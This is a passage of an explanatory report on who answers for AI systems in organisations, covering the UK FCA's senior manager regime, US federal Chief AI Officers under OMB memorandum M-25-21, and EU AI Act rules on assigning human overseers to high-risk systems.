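The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement from the regulator's conversations with industry, its supervision of firms and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the FCA's help. An analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reproduced in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), divides the document into three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

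*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), a short media alert, reports that the FCA found AI governance lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings at more than 200 firms.

A firm can truthfully report that it has named an accountable person while its staff remain unsure who decides whether to suspend a particular model. This could explain why accountability was found to be unclear even though the regime is meant to clarify it and most firms in the regulators' 2024 survey had reported naming someone.

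Lawyers differed over how much the document helped. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their AI systems with the FCA's examples and to prepare evidence that they meet its expectations. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shine "little light on regulatory expectations", and argued that AI exposes a gap in the accountability of senior management.

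Rundle's complaint has force because a manager facing a fine needs to know the minimum required, while examples of good practice describe what better firms do. Someone can fall well short of those firms without acting unreasonably. Examples of poor practice help more, because they identify some conduct that is clearly inadequate, but most firms probably fall in the wide range between the two. The FCA might reply that any fixed minimum, such as a set number of test cases, would suit neither a mortgage lender nor a share-trading app, and would soon be out of date. That is a fair reason to rely on principles, but a less satisfying reason to penalise an individual for misreading them.

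The document changes managers' legal position in one respect. The FCA's list of factors includes what a manager knew or should have known about regulators' concerns. Before October 2026, an executive could say that the FCA had never told anyone that gaps in monitoring AI were a problem across the industry, but that excuse is now much weaker.

A month later the FCA turned to AI agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to develop or deploy them in financial services. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. Managers therefore cannot argue that they are not responsible because an agent acted on its own initiative. As in Geale's evidence ten months earlier, the FCA tells managers that they must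 answer for the system, but not how much checking would be enough.

### A tool that fails one customer in twenty

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard invented a case that shows how hard the standard is to apply. A senior manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot and made decisions much faster. Advisers have warned that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of limitations in the technology that nobody can yet overcome, and the manager's firm puts imperfect safeguards in place. After launch, the average wait for a decision falls from a month to two days. In 95% of cases, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the tool. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly and customers suffer serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the matter arguable.

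The defence has several good arguments. The manager ran a pilot, took advice, added safeguards and was trying to help customers, nearly all of whom gained. Slow decisions also harm customers, such as a family that waits a month for an insurer to pay for a new boiler. The manager knew there was a risk, but if that alone were enough for culpability, an executive who commissioned honest advice would be worse off than one who never asked. The 5% figure became known only after the approval, so using it to condemn that decision would be hindsight.

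The word "deliberate" in the FCA's guidance should not weaken the defence much either. It makes more sense to read it as meaning that the manager deliberately did something wrong, and nothing in the example suggests that. If it covered any deliberate decision, such as the decision to launch the tool, nearly every honest mistake of judgement would count as culpable, because managers make nearly all their decisions deliberately.

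The case against the manager starts with the 95% of cases in which the tool reached the same result as the old process, only faster and no more accurately. The other 5% are new victims, unless the old process would have failed them too. At an insurer that decides 20,000 claims a year, 1,000 people would be seriously harmed every year so that the other 19,000 could hear sooner.

The pilot also looks odd given the failure rate. If a tool fails one customer in twenty, the chance that a random sample of 100 cases contains no failures is about 0.6% (0.95^100). Even a modest pilot should therefore have revealed the problem, if somebody checked the outcomes properly. If the tool "tested well", the likely explanations are that the firm measured speed instead of outcomes, that it piloted the tool on simple claims, or that something changed after the launch. Only the last is much help to the manager,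 and even then the firm should have been watching for such changes.

The tool's speed also weakens the defence. It cut the time taken from a month to two days, so the insurer could have had a person review every refusal, taken a week over it, and still served customers far faster than before. A regulator would want to know whether anyone proposed this and, if so, why the manager turned it down.

The example does not cover what happened after the launch, which may matter more than the approval. At 20,000 claims a year, the insurer decides about 385 a week, of which about 19 go badly wrong. If a manager has staff re-examine 50 randomly chosen decisions each week, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one failure in the first week and a more than 99% chance by the end of the second, when the tool will have harmed about 38 people. A manager who waits for complaints to accumulate might take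 six months to notice, by which time it will have harmed about 500. The two managers could deserve quite different treatment even if they approved the same tool on the same evidence, because the duty of responsibility covers failing to stop a breach as well as failing to prevent one. These figures assume that staff can recognise a bad outcome. They usually can for a refused insurance claim, but the harm from pension advice may take decades to appear.

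Addleshaw Goddard are probably right that approving the tool would not make the manager culpable, if the pilot measured outcomes and the failures came from something the pilot could not have detected. But on the facts they give, a regulator would have several good questions to ask before reaching the philosophical problem of a manager who acted reasonably in using a tool that did not. Their claim that no existing guidance settles the case is more convincing. Nobody has published an acceptable failure rate, and the FCA would be unlikely to give a number to a manager who asked in advance whether 1% or 5% was tolerable.

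### Who has been penalised

The most useful precedent is the failure of an ordinary computer system at TSB, a British bank then owned by the Spanish group Sabadell. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform did not work properly. Customers could not reach their accounts online or by phone, every branch had problems, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The FCA and the PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. By then it had also paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

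In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer at the time of the migration, £81,620. The fine would have been £116,600 without the 30% discount he received for agreeing to settle. TSB had outsourced the new platform to SABIS, an IT company in the Sabadell group, which relied on many subcontractors. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed and supervised this arrangement adequately. TSB did not formally reassess SABIS's ability and capacity as the project went on, and did not obtain enough assurance that SABIS was ready to run the platform. SABIS had confirmed its readiness in writing, but for some subcontractors it was passing on statements about what they expected to be able to do. TSB needed evidence of the work those subcontractors had already done.

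The PRA's case depended on Abarca having accepted a supplier's word when the stakes called for proof, not on his having written faulty code or been able to predict which component would fail. A bank that buys an AI system is often in the same position. The supplier promises that its model will be accurate and fair, the model may be built on another company's model, and an executive has to decide whether the promise is enough. After the TSB case, a manager who launches such a system with only a supplier's letter as evidence is taking an obvious personal risk.

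The TSB case is a limited precedent for AI. TSB could reasonably have demanded more information from SABIS because both belonged to the same group, whereas an outside model developer may simply refuse. Engineers can also load-test a banking platform against a specification before launch and know fairly well what a pass means. An AI system has no complete specification of a good answer, and it may behave differently after its supplier updates it. The case is therefore useful for judging a manager who did not ask for evidence, but much less so if the manager asked and could not get it.

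Regulators have published only a handful of penalties under the regime since it began in 2016, including Abarca's, and the best-known cases rest on the conduct rules, not the duty of responsibility. The first was against Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, whom the FCA and the PRA fined a total of £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The FCA later banned him from senior posts over a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. These cases concerned personal behaviour, so they give little indication of how regulators would judge an executive who supervised a complicated system badly. As a result, Abarca's case carries more weight than a single settled penalty should.

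The number is small partly because the regime reached insurers only in December 2018 and most other firms a year later, and regulators judge earlier conduct under the rules that applied at the time. Another reason may be that it is hard for outsiders to prove what a reasonable person would have done inside a company.

None of the published penalties appears to concern AI. Addleshaw Goddard wrote in early 2026 that regulators had decided the existing cases mainly in a pre-AI era. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) described possible future enforcement over AI as most likely to arise from breaches of existing obligations, and listed failures of governance and oversight first. In October 2026, lawyers interviewed by Law360 were still warning of a future crackdown, through both supervision and enforcement.

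A crackdown might start with supervisors, who can press a firm to suspend a model or repair its controls without accusing anyone of misconduct. This would protect customers sooner than a fine, but it would not produce a published decision showing other managers what counts as reasonable. Abarca's fine came five years after TSB's failed migration. At that pace, the first ruling on a manager who mishandled an AI system in 2026 would arrive in 2031 and would probably concern software the firm had already replaced.

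## US federal Chief AI Officers

Unlike most British senior managers, a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) in a US federal agency usually does not run the part of the organisation that uses the AI. At a housing agency that uses software to sort loan applications, for example, somebody else is in charge of loans. The CAIO keeps the agency's list of AI systems, advises its leaders, encourages colleagues to use more AI and checks that they have safeguards for the riskier systems. No regulator can fine a CAIO when one of those systems fails.

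The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sets the rules for Chief AI Officers. Its memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, has governed the post since April 2025 and was still in force in early December 2026.

### From responsible officials to Chief AI Officers

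The Chief AI Officer post grew out of a looser arrangement under Executive Order 13960, which Donald Trump signed in December 2020. The order set principles for federal use of AI and required agencies to list their AI uses and name "responsible officials" to put the principles into practice. It did not cover independent regulators.

Agencies complied poorly with these early requirements. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by key federal AI directives. Nearly half of agencies had failed to publish an inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 23 of the 24 largest and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

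Joe Biden made the role a senior post. His executive order of October 2023 placed over 100 requirements on agencies, including one to appoint a CAIO. OMB set out the details in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, or M-24-10. CAIOs had to promote AI as well as manage its risks. OMB defined two kinds of risky AI, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", and agencies had to apply minimum safeguards to both. Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* gives the deadline as 1 December 2024, with extension requests due by 15 October.

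Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OMB replaced M-24-10 in April. The White House fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* announced that CAIOs would now be "change agents and AI advocates" and no longer oversee "layers of bureaucracy". Accountability for AI would mirror the existing process for government IT.

The rules changed less than this language suggests. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* makes this point, and the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the new policies largely pursued the same goals as the old ones. OMB merged the two risk categories into one, high-impact AI, and kept most of the safeguards. According to Langevin, OMB dropped affected people's right to opt out and a specific duty to look for and reduce discrimination, and added an exemption for pilot projects.

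The new standard lets a CAIO waive a safeguard when compliance would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. M-24-10 already allowed waivers on that ground, in the same words, though Langevin also considers the new standard more permissive because of it. If CAIOs now grant waivers more freely, the reason will be a change of attitude.

M-25-21 reduced the CAIO's control over individual systems in one way. M-24-10 required either the CAIO or an advisory board to evaluate a risky system independently, whereas M-25-21 allows a review by anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system. The CAIO must set up a process for these reviews but does not have to conduct or read any of them.

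### How an agency approves a high-impact system

M-25-21 gave each agency head 60 days to keep an existing CAIO or designate a new one. In the 24 largest agencies, the CAIO must belong to the Senior Executive Service (the top tier of the civil service) or hold an equivalent rank. A smaller agency can appoint someone as low as grade 14 of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which has 15 grades. The CAIO must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary or equivalent. An agency head may give the job to someone who already holds another post, such as chief information officer, if that person has significant AI expertise.

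The largest agencies also had 90 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary chairs the board and the CAIO is vice-chair. Its other members come from offices such as IT, budget, legal counsel, privacy and civil rights. A CAIO who disagrees with the head of a programme can therefore take the dispute to the deputy secretary, who outranks them both.

Suppose the housing agency wants to use its software to sort applications for government-backed loans. It must first decide whether the use is high-impact, meaning that the software's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including deciding on federal loans, making medical diagnoses, identifying criminal suspects, and hiring or firing federal employees.

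An official may think the loan software is an exception, perhaps because staff read every application in full and use the software's score only to decide which to read first. The official must then put this in writing and notify the CAIO, but doesn't need the CAIO's consent. The CAIO can overrule the decision at any time and declare the use high-impact. A use can be high-impact even with a human in the process, because if an employee approves whatever the software recommends, the software is still the principal basis for the decision. People can reasonably disagree about when the software is the principal basis, and much of the scheme depends on that judgment.

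If the use is high-impact, the agency must:

- test the software before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions;
- assess its purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights;
- monitor it for faults and harm once it is in use;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate; and
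- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

If a supplier refuses to reveal how its model works, OMB requires the agency to test the software from outside, either by sending it queries and studying the answers or by giving the supplier test data and examining the results. A British bank could do the same, but the FCA has not explicitly required it. OMB sets out further rules on buying AI in a separate memorandum.

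Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact uses met these requirements. An agency must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not meet them.

A CAIO can exempt a system from some of these requirements in two ways. The first is to certify it as a pilot of limited scale and duration. People who deal with the system must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The second is to waive one or more safeguards. The CAIO must first assess that system's risks and determine in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The CAIO must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary with the justification.

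### Who accepts the risk and who can stop the system

An official, usually not the CAIO, must also accept the loan software's risks by signing the impact assessment. Agency heads must allow "trained and accountable" officials to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", and OMB encourages agency heads to choose people who answer for the programme's results. In the housing agency, that would probably be the head of loans, who must receive any comments from the independent reviewer before signing.

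The American scheme is therefore closer to the British one than the CAIO's title implies. A journalist who wanted to know who was responsible for the loan software would probably ask for the CAIO, but the head of loans would have signed the impact assessment. OMB does not require agencies to publish these assessments, so the journalist might never find out who signed.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the CAIO can do |
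|---|---|---|
| Whether a presumed high-impact use is an exception | An official the agency considers appropriate | Overrule the official and declare the use high-impact |
| Whether to waive a safeguard | The CAIO, in coordination with other officials | Grant, refuse or revoke the waiver, but not delegate the decision |
| Whether to exempt a pilot | The CAIO | Certify the pilot or refuse |
| Whether to accept the risk | Someone the agency head has empowered, often in the programme | Set up the independent review that comes first |
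| Whether the system meets IT security rules | Officials under a separate process, usually overseen by the chief information officer | Nothing, unless the CAIO also has a role in that process |
| Whether to stop a system without the safeguards | The agency | Share responsibility, though M-25-21 doesn't specify who gives the order |
| How much money and staff to provide | The agency head and chief financial officer | Advise |

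Together, the CAIO's powers can amount to a veto. If the head of loans decides that the software is not high-impact and nobody has tested it, the CAIO can overrule that decision and refuse a waiver. The agency must then stop using the software. But the CAIO can do this only when a safeguard is missing or badly done. If the head of loans completes every step and then accepts a risk that the CAIO considers reckless, the CAIO can only appeal to the governance board or the agency head.

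Agencies vary these arrangements in their compliance plans, which they must publish every two years until 2036. At the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, staff send waiver requests to both the CAIO and a board of senior officials, and an AI safety team reviews uses that might be high-impact. The National Archives lets its CAIO grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still working out its procedures when Langevin compared the plans in March 2026.

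M-25-21 contains no personal penalty for a CAIO who grants an unwise waiver, or for an official who accepts a risk without reading the file. An agency that fails to comply loses the use of the system. OMB may hold "periodic accountability reviews", and auditors, members of Congress and reporters can ask difficult questions. An agency head can remove a CAIO, and the ordinary civil service rules on misconduct and poor performance still apply. These checks meet Bovens's definition of accountability, but they are far weaker than the British threat of a personal fine. M-25-21 also doesn't help a rejected loan applicant, because OMB specified that it creates no rights for the public.

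### Defence and national security

M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence and weapons systems. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum safeguards for their other AI, although OMB encourages them to comply. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has a narrower exemption. It must apply the safeguards to high-impact AI outside national security systems, such as software that screens applicants for civilian jobs, but it doesn't have to list its individual uses of AI in an inventory. This makes it hard for outsiders to check its compliance.

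Military and intelligence officials follow their own policies, including a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. They face at least as much pressure to adopt AI. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to protect the most advanced models from foreign adversaries.

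Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Government Accountability Office found that the office assigned in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. Yet the Department of Defense accounts for about $90 billion of the $91.8 billion that federal AI contracts could eventually be worth, according to Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*.

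A senior official cannot personally examine hundreds of systems and has to rely on an office like this one for information. When the office has only three people, most of the official's information will come from those who build or want the systems. The seven vacancies do not prove that any particular system went unchecked, since other people in the military also test equipment and review its legality.

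### Who holds the post

The best public record of who the CAIOs are comes from journalists. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, updated on 19 October 2026, covers the White House and 25 agencies and sub-agencies. The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), made agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), so some CAIOs have become chief SI officers.

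The new name did not change the post's powers. The lawyer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department extended the new wording to official titles but kept the existing legal language.

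GovCIO Media could name the person in charge of AI at 18 of the 25 agencies. At least ten of these people held another senior technology or data post. For example, the chief information officers of the Commerce and Labor departments were also their chief AI officers, and one person at the Federal Trade Commission was chief AI officer, acting chief information officer and acting chief data officer. Seven of the 18 were only acting chief AI officers.

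Agencies were already combining the CAIO role with other posts by the end of the Biden administration. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), a study of CAIO appointments from that period, has a section on "dual-hatted" officers. In a survey of federal chief data officers that ran into January 2026, 30% of respondents said they had also been CAIO in 2025. GovCIO Media's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* gives the response rate as 12% of 189 people, or about 23 replies, so the 30% represents roughly seven officials.

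A CAIO who is also chief information officer can have more authority, because they run the department that can switch systems off. But the second post leaves less time for AI work, because a chief information officer must also deal with cyberattacks, ageing computers and a large budget, any of which may seem more urgent than the quality of an impact assessment. Combining the posts also removes a check, since the same person may buy a system, promote it and decide whether to waive its safeguards.

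GovCIO Media listed the CAIO as unknown at six of the 25 agencies, including the departments of Justice, Energy and Homeland Security. It found no clear successor to the Justice Department's first CAIO, who left in early 2025. OMB may well know more, because agencies must tell it within 30 days when the post changes hands or falls vacant, but M-25-21 doesn't require them to announce the change publicly. Official documents can also be misleading. The Interior Department's compliance plan names a CAIO whose LinkedIn profile has shown a different job title since February 2026. A member of the public with a complaint has little chance of finding out who holds the post if reporters cannot.

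Turnover has been high. GovCIO Media identified only two people who took the post before 2025 and still held it, at the Department of Agriculture and GSA, although it gave no start date for several others. Homeland Security's CAIO arrived in March 2025 and left in August 2026. An acting CAIO at the National Science Foundation lasted nine months. A new CAIO inherits predecessors' waivers, pilots and high-impact decisions, and must recertify each waiver annually without having seen the original argument. Thompson described this difficulty in 1980.

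Staff and budgets are harder to trace. OMB tells agencies to provide "appropriate" resources but sets no minimum. Langevin found that some CAIOs were career officials with dedicated staff, while others combined the role with unrelated work and had little support. The federal agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C., named funding and staffing as pressures, according to the trade publication FedScoop.

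### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had to document their safeguards or stop using the systems by 3 April 2026, so the deadline is the best test of the scheme so far. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and read the updated inventories that some had posted.

| Agency | Result around the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or returned them to development |
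| Labor | Reported full compliance for its only high-impact use |
| NASA | Told reporters that its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Decided that a records system was no longer high-impact, and had not met every requirement for its one remaining deployed use |
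| Energy | Decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at a laboratory were no longer high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Posted no updated inventory and did not answer the reporters |

The deadline made some agencies act. Veterans Affairs took four systems out of use, and the Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short of federal standards. Neither agency said whether its CAIO had ordered this, so these cases show that a rule with a deadline can stop AI systems, but not that a CAIO can.

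The figures for Veterans Affairs also need some caution, because a completed inventory field shows only that somebody reported a test, not how good the test was. NASA's contradictory answers show that a spokesperson's assurance can differ greatly from the agency's own records. Even perfect compliance would not deal with every risk. In 2026 GAO compared OMB's guidance with ten privacy problems that experts had identified in the use of AI, and concluded that agencies needed further direction to protect sensitive data. It suggested using the Chief AI Officer Council, in which OMB brings together the CAIOs of the largest agencies, to share ways of dealing with these problems.

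The Department of Homeland Security's absence is the most troubling. Its agents use the Mobile Fortify app to photograph people and identify them from biometric records, and the department classifies this as a high-impact use. When FedScoop published its article, the department had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because officials had known about the deadline for a year. By October, GovCIO Media could not tell whether the department had a CAIO.

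Most agencies had few high-impact AI uses to deal with because they had classified few that way. FedScoop reported that the Department of Health and Human Services listed almost 450 AI uses in its inventory and classified only two as high-impact. Veterans Affairs had 90. Some of this gap is reasonable, since Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system and uses AI to help read breast exams and colonoscopies. FedScoop could not establish that the health department had misclassified anything. Some of the reclassified systems look like sensible exceptions, because an office assistant such as Copilot is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights.

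Still, an agency that reclassifies a system just as the deadline arrives no longer has to finish the safeguards or stop using the system. A CAIO can reverse such a decision, but FedScoop's article mentions no CAIO who did. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gave officials another reason to classify fewer uses as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. OMB's list presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for hiring decisions, so OPM must be distinguishing between supporting a decision and being the basis for it. A manager with 2,000 applications and a ranked list may find that distinction hard to apply.

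This also helps to explain why waivers are so rare. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention them, and it found only one in use. The Energy Department's CAIO had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though the department did not classify the tool as high-impact and so didn't need to review it. An official who wants to avoid a safeguard can more easily conclude that the software only supports the decision than use a waiver, which requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB, a published justification and an annual renewal.

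Outsiders cannot tell how often CAIOs refuse waivers, because CAIOs must report to OMB when they grant or revoke one but not when they refuse one. A strict CAIO who rejected ten requests and a passive one who received none would both show zero waivers in the public record. Requiring agencies to publish refusals would take very little work and would give outsiders some direct evidence of whether CAIOs use their authority.

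### Promoting AI and policing it

A CAIO is supposed to both increase and restrain an agency's use of AI. The usual objection is that nobody can be trusted to do both, particularly when superiors reward only one. Denford and colleagues describe the change from Biden to Trump as a move from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance", and conclude that CAIOs are now judged mainly on successful implementation. If they are right, a CAIO who declares the loan software high-impact delays a project that would have counted as a success, and gets no credit for the bad decisions the delay prevented.

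They base part of this on who sits on the Chief AI Officer Council. Eight of the nine members they identified under Trump came from another government job, compared with about a fifth of the members under Biden. They interpret this as a shift from generating ideas to putting AI into operation. This evidence is weak because their lists include two secretaries of state, Antony Blinken and Marco Rubio, who were not CAIOs, and the Trump list includes the former Justice Department CAIO, who left in early 2025, according to GovCIO Media. The memoranda and the fact sheet support their argument better.

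Supporters of the new emphasis argue that an officer whose only job is to reject projects soon stops hearing about new ones. Staff bring their plans early to an officer who can find them money, data and technical help, and that officer can suggest a safer design before anyone signs a contract. Denford and colleagues acknowledge that the new emphasis may raise the CAIO's status and bring the role closer to the officials who deliver services. A deputy secretary may also take an objection more seriously when it comes from a CAIO known to favor AI.

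The example of Veterans Affairs gives this reply some support. Its acting CAIO publicly promotes AI as a "force multiplier", yet the department declared far more high-impact uses than the other agencies in FedScoop's article and documented safeguards for all of them. But hospitals had a culture of testing and review long before they had AI, so the safeguards may be due to the department's doctors.

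Enthusiasm is most useful with systems that could do little harm, where the main danger is that an agency wastes money or never tries something helpful. With high-impact systems, the CAIO sometimes has to disappoint powerful people, and may then lose influence that depended on being helpful. In April 2025, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told MeriTalk that the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, might not be following many of the core safeguards when using AI. A grade 14 official at a small agency seems very unlikely to stop a team with the president's support, even if the memorandum permits it.

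Chief AI Officers and British senior managers both have reasons to favour adopting AI, but only the senior managers risk a personal fine, which gives them a reason for caution.

An agency could reduce the conflict without waiting for OMB. M-25-21 lets it choose which official decides whether a use is high-impact, and it could choose one of the privacy or civil rights staff who already sit on the governance board. The CAIO could still overrule that official, but only to add safeguards to a system the official had judged not to be high-impact.

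## The people EU deployers must assign to oversee AI

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for a high-risk AI system between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. When a European bank buys lending software, the supplier is the provider and must build software that people can oversee. The bank is the deployer and must assign people to oversee it.

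Some organisations will have to do both. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), an organisation becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on another company's high-risk system, or if it creates an AI agent for a high-risk purpose such as sifting CVs.

These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for lending software. Until then the Act does not require any deployer to assign an overseer, so there is no record yet of whom deployers choose or what the overseers stop.

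### Article 26(2), word by word

In a single sentence, Article 26(2) of the Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and "the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the full text.

In law, a natural person is a human being, not a company. The bank therefore cannot assign oversight to its IT contracting firm or to a second AI system that checks the first, although its overseers may use such a system as a tool. A committee is not a natural person either, so a bank that wants a committee to oversee the software should presumably assign each member individually. The wording does not require an overseer to be an employee.

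The word "necessary" sets no fixed level of skill or authority. Article 14, the corresponding rule for providers, requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Someone overseeing software that rejects loan applications on its own will need more skill and authority than someone overseeing software that only sets the order in which staff read them.

To be competent, an overseer of lending software, for example, must be able to recognise a bad lending decision and know enough about the software to see where it is likely to make one. The Act's preamble mentions an adequate level of AI literacy as part of competence.

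Training is a separate requirement. A loan officer with twenty years' experience may judge borrowers well but not know that the software does badly with self-employed people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened the Act's general rule on staff training. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change Article 26(2), so a bank that offers its overseers a course, and assigns them even though they learned nothing from it, may satisfy the general rule but not Article 26(2).

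The Act does not define authority, but a loan officer has very little of it, whatever their job title, if they need a superior's permission to approve anyone the software has refused. The Act does not define support either, but it would sensibly include time, technical help and access to the applicant's file. An overseer who must check 400 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has just over a minute for each. A regulator could object to that workload as a lack of support even if the overseer were an expert with full power to reverse every decision.

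### What the provider must build

A bank cannot give its loan officers the power to reverse a decision if the software has no way of accepting the reversal. Article 14 deals with this by regulating the design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
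- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a supplier of lending software might build the system to hide the score until the loan officer has recorded an opinion. It might also instruct the bank to have a second officer review every large loan.

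The item on automation bias is the weakest. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. In experiments, people have often failed to catch an AI system's errors even when that was their job.

Information must also travel back from the bank, because the supplier will not see most of what happens after the sale.

| Who gives it | Who receives it | What they must hand over |
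|---|---|---|
| Provider | Deployer | A system that people can oversee, with instructions on its purpose, proper use and oversight measures |
| Deployer | Overseer | Training, authority and support |
| Deployer | Provider | Relevant findings from monitoring, and reports of risks and serious incidents |
| Deployer | Market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems | Reports of risks and serious incidents and, in some sectors, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights |
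| Deployer | People the system is used on, including its own workers | Notice that it is using the system |

### Monitoring and suspension

Article 26(5) requires the bank to monitor the lending software according to the supplier's instructions. If the bank has reason to think the software may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the supplier or distributor and the regulator.

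Deployers must report a serious incident immediately, first to the supplier. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Lending software that unlawfully discriminated against women could therefore cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone.

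These duties belong to the bank, but a loan officer may be the first to notice that the software keeps refusing nurses who work night shifts. Article 26 contains no rule on how that observation should reach someone who can suspend the software. If a busy team leader doesn't pass it on, the bank may go on using the software for months. A regulator would then have to decide whether the bank had "reason to consider" the software dangerous when only one junior employee did. A bank could avoid this problem by letting overseers report concerns directly to whoever controls the software.

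A bank or other financial firm meets the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This concession mentions only monitoring, so the firm would apparently still have to suspend dangerous software and report incidents. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months.

### Two people for a biometric match

The Act sets a minimum number of people only for the use of remote biometric identification systems. These compare people's faces or other features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A football club might use one, where the law allows it, to spot banned fans at the gate. Under Article 14(5), the club cannot act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Article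 14(5) does not mention support, which Article 26(2) requires for overseers in general.

How much the second check helps depends on how "separately" the two people judge the match. If each checker wrongly accepts one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one false match in 25. But two people looking at the same strong resemblance will often make the same mistake, and a second checker who can see the first one's answer may add almost nothing.

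EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, they still generally need authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. They also cannot make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a match.

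### Describing the oversight in writing

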